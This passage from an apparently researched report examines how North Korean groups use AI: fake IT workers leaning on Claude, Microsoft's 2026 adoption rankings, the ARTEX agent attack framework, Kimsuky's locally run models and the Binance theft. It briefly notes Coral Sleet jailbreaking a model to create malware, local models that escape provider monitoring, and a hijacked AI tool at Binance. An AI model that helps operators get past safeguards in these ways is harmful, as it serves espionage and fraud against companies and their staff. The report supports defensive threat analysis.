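Anthropic also found the fake job applicants among its users. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, covers many accounts that Anthropic traced through public reports and private exchanges with other investigators. Anthropic attributed the accounts to North Korean operatives without OpenAI's reservations. In a shorter description of the case, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the operatives had used its Claude models to get and keep remote jobs at US Fortune 500 technology companies.

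The workers seemed to depend on Claude, and Anthropic wrote that they "appear unable to perform basic technical tasks or professional communication" without AI. Work on the visible parts of websites and applications made up 61% of their activity, and other programming a further 26%. Most of their requests were therefore for help with the work their employers were paying for, and only a smaller part can have been for the deception that got them hired. In Anthropic's view, operators could now simulate competence without the extensive technical training they had once needed.

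The claim that these workers depend on AI is stronger than the claim that it saves them time, and harder to prove. Provider logs do not show what people could do unaided, and skilled programmers also give simple work to a model because it is quicker. Anthropic's use of "appear" is therefore appropriate. Still, people who need help with both elementary code and ordinary messages to colleagues would probably struggle to keep an engineering job on their own.

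In September 2025 the South Korean security company Genians reported that a Kimsuky phishing lure carried a forged military ID made with ChatGPT. This connected ChatGPT's output to a specific lure, which OpenAI could not do for the phishing texts in its logs. The forged ID is a weaker example of AI replacing a skill than the remote workers are, because forging a picture of a card takes some practice with image-editing software, and a state espionage group could presumably find someone who can do it.

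OpenAI's finding of "no new capability" and Anthropic's findings can both be correct, because the two companies made different comparisons. OpenAI compared its models' output with what was already public. By that measure, a model adds nothing new when it writes code that a competent person could have assembled from manuals and open-source projects. Anthropic compared what the workers did using Claude with what they could have done without it. A worker who cannot build a web page gains a capability when Claude builds one, even though millions of programmers can already do so.

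OpenAI applied its verdict only to the hacking cases of February and October. In the two job-fraud cases it said it could not judge the impact, so Anthropic's finding does not contradict what OpenAI wrote about them. For hackers the verdict is plausible by either comparison, since Kimsuky was breaking into computers long before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI also observed that the hackers and scammers it banned were fitting AI into their existing ways of working. Its measure has a practical advantage, because outsiders who know what a model produced can check whether the same material was already public, but they can seldom check what an anonymous user was unable to do.

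The job scheme's income, however, depends on how many people can pass for engineers and keep their jobs, so the public availability of the information AI provides is the wrong measure of its effect. Tutorials on building websites have been free for decades, and they did not quickly turn untrained people into employable engineers. If AI reduces the training people need, North Korea can place more of them without developing new techniques. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published figures that would show whether this has happened.

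Anthropic has since adopted a broader measure. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines "uplift" as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Saving time and replacing skills both count. Citing cases including a Russian espionage group and a criminal extortion ring, Anthropic argued that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It added that investigators can no longer rely on an operation's sophistication to identify who is behind it. If so, a cluster like the Korean-language accounts of October 2025 would become even harder to attribute, because well-made tools would no longer suggest that a state was involved.

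## Microsoft's 2026 reports and evidence from outside the chatbot logs

OpenAI and Google based their North Korean cases mainly on what people typed into ChatGPT and Gemini. In 2026 Microsoft published three reports that rely more on other traces the groups left, such as phishing files, fake companies, malware and traffic on victims' networks.

### Fake workers and early agents, March 2026

Microsoft published the first report on 6 March. Most of its detailed examples concern Jasper Sleet, the IT worker scheme, and Coral Sleet, which combines fraudulent employment with malware. Both probably exist to earn money, and Microsoft thought AI's effect was easiest to see in such work because greater efficiency directly increases its scale. A worker who can apply for more jobs, or hold more at once, brings in more wages.

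Jasper Sleet used AI platforms to create false identities for job applicants. It had them list names suited to a particular culture, with email formats to match. It also had them identify the skills requested in advertisements for software jobs, then wrote those skills into the false identities. In some cases it used slightly altered versions of the same AI-generated portrait on résumés for different applicants. A staffing agency that receives several of these résumés might notice the repeated portrait, but an employer that receives only one has nothing to compare it with. In interviews, some workers used voice-changing software to hide their accents.

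Once hired, the workers used AI for code and messages, as OpenAI had also found. They also used it to keep a false identity's tone consistent across emails, chats and documents. Microsoft noted that many honest employees use AI in the same way. Employers therefore can't find these workers by looking for AI use, and Microsoft advised watching instead for unusual behaviour by accounts with valid passwords.

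Microsoft wrote that the workers had "prompted" AI platforms, which suggests somebody saw the requests. It did not name the platforms or explain how it learned what the workers asked.

Coral Sleet used AI for more technical work, including generating, refining and sometimes rewriting parts of its malware with AI coding tools. It also used AI agents for every step of preparing a lure, from building a fake company's website to setting up remote servers and testing the malicious program. According to Microsoft, the group created new malware by jailbreaking a model. Gemini had resisted the jailbreaks described in Google's January 2025 report, but Microsoft did not name the model Coral Sleet used.

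Coral Sleet was an early case of hackers using AI agents. Microsoft had not yet seen them do so on a large scale, and gave unreliability and operational risk as the main reasons. An agent can make a mistake that exposes an operation before anyone has checked its work. In most of the AI use Microsoft saw, hackers used the models to produce text, code or images, but chose the aims and targets themselves and decided whether to deploy anything.

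### Four stages of adoption, October 2026

On 29 October Microsoft ranked the most active North Korean groups by how far they had taken up AI. Its four stages run from "emerging", for groups that are still experimenting, through "expanding" and "accelerating" to "operationalized", where AI is part of a group's whole workflow. IntelFusions lists eight groups in its account of the ranking, and the South Korean daily Seoul Shinmun gives the same number in *北 해킹 조직, AI로 몇 분만에 한국 겨냥 피싱 수십개 제작* (2026). None of the eight is at the lowest stage.

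| Group | Stage | Activity | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Sleet | Operationalized | Fake recruiters for three invented companies | Inferred from speed and breadth |
| Coral Sleet | Operationalized | Planting malware in private code repositories since April 2026 | "Highly likely" built the method with an AI development platform |
| Jasper Sleet | Operationalized | False job applicants and employees | Reported use for résumés, interview answers and identities |
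| Diamond Sleet | Accelerating | Fake telecom companies; renewed targeting of oil and gas | No direct trace in IntelFusions' account |
| Onyx Sleet | Accelerating | Over 100 PDF lures; intrusion with ARTEX, an AI agent tool | Lures "highly likely" from an AI platform; ARTEX observed |
| Pearl Sleet | Accelerating | Intrusion with ARTEX | Observed |
| Sapphire Sleet | Accelerating | Malware in an August 2026 compromise of Rust software | "Likely" |
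| Emerald Sleet | Expanding | Voice and video | "Possible" |

The stages describe how widely a group uses AI, not how skilled its hackers are or how much damage it does. So Jasper Sleet, whose workers mostly write applications and do office work, can be at a higher stage than Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, which have AI agents that can break into networks.

Jade Sleet's place at the top is the most surprising, because in March the Microsoft analyst Greg Schlomer had named it as one of the bureaucratic groups that took up AI later than the IT workers. Either the group changed quickly or Microsoft had since found activity it had missed.

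The main published evidence for Jade Sleet is a recruiting campaign. IntelFusions reports that between 8 and 12 June 2026 the group posed as an AI-powered blockchain intelligence company and approached people who worked in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment. It then repeated the approach with two more invented companies. For each company, the group had separate web domains, social media profiles and industry knowledge. IntelFusions places all three in a single week but gives exact dates only for the first.

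Microsoft could observe the domains, the profiles and the approaches to targets. It inferred from their speed and breadth that Jade Sleet had used generative AI to learn about its targets and reach more of them. The inference is reasonable, because each false company needs a lot of plausible writing about a specialised business. But a well-staffed team could set up three companies in a week without AI, particularly if it had prepared the material beforehand, and the date a website goes up does not show how long the writing took.

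Microsoft had the actual PDF lures that Onyx Sleet made. The group created them in August and September 2026 and used them in mass phishing against South Korean users, according to IntelFusions. One person could write a hundred files in two months by hand, at fewer than two a day, so the sign of automation is that the group produced dozens at a time within minutes. Quick production also makes the lures harder to block, because a filter that recognises one file may miss a new version of it.

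The evidence is weaker for some of the other groups. Sapphire Sleet's August malware compiled part of its code while running, most likely to get past defences. This was a marked improvement on the group's earlier tools, which either AI or a better programmer could explain. Microsoft also named Cursor, a commercial AI coding tool, among the products that had "likely" helped several groups write, repair and disguise code.

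Diamond Sleet targeted the oil and gas sector for the first time since 2023. The change of target may reflect new orders from the government and is not in itself evidence that the group used AI.

In both March and October, Microsoft judged that people were still directing the operations and that none had become fully autonomous. IntelFusions described the change as old goals pursued much faster.

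Much of Microsoft's October advice concerns checks on people. Microsoft recommended calling an applicant's referees by phone or video, looking for phone numbers and social profiles that several applicants share, and being suspicious of anyone who cannot appear on camera in several interviews. Microsoft had reported in March that hackers were using deepfake video to hide their identities, so a face on camera is weaker proof than it used to be. The March report also listed signs that can reveal some deepfakes. The false face may slip when the person moves quickly, a hand passes in front of it or the light changes, and the lips may lag slightly behind the voice.

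### ARTEX

The strongest evidence of AI agents in North Korean intrusions concerns ARTEX, a framework for penetration testing. Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. In ARTEX, the user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack with little or no human involvement. IntelFusions reports that Microsoft had seen Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet using ARTEX since late October.

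Robinson (2026) reports in *Microsoft lists Salt Typhoon among ARTEX users* that a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX as open-source code, with a Chinese-language interface, in July 2026. The Chinese security company ThreatBook said that ARTEX began as a personal project of one of its product leaders, lacked built-in security controls, and became closed source on 8 October because attackers had misused it. Other developers already had copies and kept releasing their own versions. ThreatBook also sells an enterprise edition, which it says works only within limits that customers have authorised. Robinson found no published report showing which version any of the state groups had used.

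Closing ARTEX's source did not keep it from the two North Korean groups, which Microsoft saw using it some weeks later. Microsoft took their quick adoption as a sign that North Korea will adopt new AI tools as soon as they appear. The dates support a slightly weaker claim, because ARTEX had been public for about three months when Microsoft first saw the groups using it, and Microsoft cannot know how long they had been trying it before then.

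Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (25 November 2026) names Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet among six groups that had used the ARTEX framework to speed up "their existing workflows", which consisted of exploring networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. Of the other four groups, three are Chinese and one is a criminal group based in Cambodia.

*Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX brings no new attack techniques. It uses common, existing testing tools but works faster. It sends many kinds of request in a short time, and when one fails it tries a variation or moves on at once. Microsoft said ARTEX could get from first exploring a network to lasting, privileged access "in a matter of minutes". Robinson adds that the time depends on the configuration and the victim's defences, and that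 it took up to three hours in several real intrusions by the Chinese group Storm-0940.

Even three hours can be too little time for defenders to respond. If an attack starts in the evening and security staff don't read their alerts until the next morning, the intruder already controls important accounts by then, whereas a slower human attacker might still be looking for a way in.

ARTEX's speed can also expose the attacker. Greig reports that the tool does nothing to hide by default and usually sends a large volume of unusual traffic from a single source. Users can change the internet address and some other details, but the rapid bursts of varied requests remain recognisable. Robinson notes that recognising them depends on logs that some organisations do not collect by default. A thief who needs an hour inside a network may accept the risk of detection, but Onyx Sleet is a spying group, and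 being noticed can ruin its operations. ARTEX is therefore probably better suited to finding a way into a network than to staying there.

Little is public about what the North Korean groups achieved with ARTEX. According to Robinson, every operational example in the November report that names a group concerns Storm-0940. For Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, Microsoft refers readers to its earlier reporting, and IntelFusions' account of the October report mentions no victim or successful break-in. Greig describes ARTEX attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, which are plausible targets for North Korean groups, but does not attribute the attacks to North Korea.

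Microsoft first saw these groups with ARTEX only days before the October report, so it also had very little time to watch them before judging their operations to be human-directed. The judgement may still be right, because a person who chooses the victim and the goal is directing an operation even if agents do everything in between. But the person in such an operation has less to do than in March, when people were still making most of the decisions along the way. Google's earlier finding that Onyx Sleet had sent thousands of automated prompts about software flaws makes it more plausible that this group would hand work to agents.

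### Models on Kimsuky's own machines

An agent framework needs a language model to do the planning, and hackers can run one on their own computers instead of using a commercial service.

In August 2026 the security company Genians reported that Kimsuky (Emerald Sleet) had been preparing to do this. According to AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026), Genians found Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running and managing models locally, on servers it linked to one of the group's campaigns. The servers also held Cursor and software for building AI agents.

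Kimsuky had also set up document search using "retrieval-augmented generation". In this method, a program finds passages relevant to a question in a collection of files, and the model uses them to write its answer. A spy who has stolen thousands of emails could ask what a diplomat thinks about sanctions without reading every email. With a local model, the emails would never leave the group's own machines.

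AsiaOne describes audio software that Genians found as speech-to-text, which would help the group search recordings. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* describes it as text-to-speech, which could produce a false voice for a phone call. Text-to-speech would fit the "possible" AI-generated voices that Microsoft reported for Emerald Sleet in October, but because the accounts disagree, it is unsafe to count either finding as support for the other.

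TechRadar reports that Genians spent months on the tracking and based its conclusions on logs from the servers. Genians described what it found as "a consistent process of capability development". The wording is careful, because installed software is much stronger evidence of a group's capabilities than of its actions. Neither AsiaOne nor TechRadar mentions a stolen document that Kimsuky was shown to have analysed with a model. The clearest output was a set of decoy documents on finance and cryptocurrency that appeared to be AI-generated. AsiaOne could not verify the findings independently.

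Account bans cannot stop this kind of use because there is no account to close. Once someone has downloaded a model's files, the developer cannot take them back, add new safeguards to that copy or see what the user asks. The questions Emerald Sleet asked before February 2024 passed through OpenAI's servers. With a local model, investigators have to find the hackers' machines, as Genians did, or recognise the results when they reach a victim.

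According to TechRadar, Genians also found that Kimsuky had acquired software libraries for connecting to commercial AI services. A likely reason is that models that fit on an ordinary computer are usually weaker than the leading commercial ones. The group could use a local model for stolen documents and a commercial one for harder programming. The provider's logs would then show only the less sensitive part of its work.

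Emerald Sleet may therefore not belong at the bottom of Microsoft's ranking. In March 2026, Microsoft illustrated the group's AI use with its questions about the Follina flaw, which Microsoft had already published two years earlier. In October the evidence was possible AI-generated voice and video. Genians describes a considerably more ambitious group. If Emerald Sleet does much of its AI work on its own machines, Microsoft would see less of it and could easily rank the group too low.

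Some hacking work can still be detected when the model runs locally. Microsoft based its judgements of Jade Sleet and Onyx Sleet on false companies and PDF files, which it could have found whichever model had helped to make them. Emerald Sleet's phishing messages also reach their targets whichever model helped to write them. The analysis of stolen documents is most likely to escape notice, because its results stay with the hackers. Other groups may run local models too, so the same gap in the evidence could affect their rankings.

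Genians found a group that was assembling tools but had not necessarily built its whole workflow around them, which also fits the label "expanding." Genians and Microsoft may also define Kimsuky slightly differently. Emerald Sleet's stage is best read as a minimum, and the group may be closer to those above it than the ranking suggests.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Microsoft calls the group Jade Sleet and had placed it among the top three groups in its ranking. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation found the hackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

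The tool belonged to Binance. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026) quoted the security executive Ori Segal, who argued that the hijacking of the victim's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal's argument qualifies the ranking, because a group can use AI throughout its work and still owe its largest theft to patience and deception, which North Korean hackers practised long before chatbots. But AI may still make a step quicker or more convincing even when the step does not require it. The sham interviews at Binance resembled a June campaign in which Jade Sleet posed as recruiters, and which Microsoft believed AI had helped to scale. The resemblance is not enough to connect that campaign to the theft, or to show that the hackers used AI in the interviews.

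The AI tool belonged to the victim, as in Google's MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE case, so account bans could not have prevented its misuse. The organisation that runs the tool has to protect it, because that organisation decides what the tool may do and who can give it instructions.
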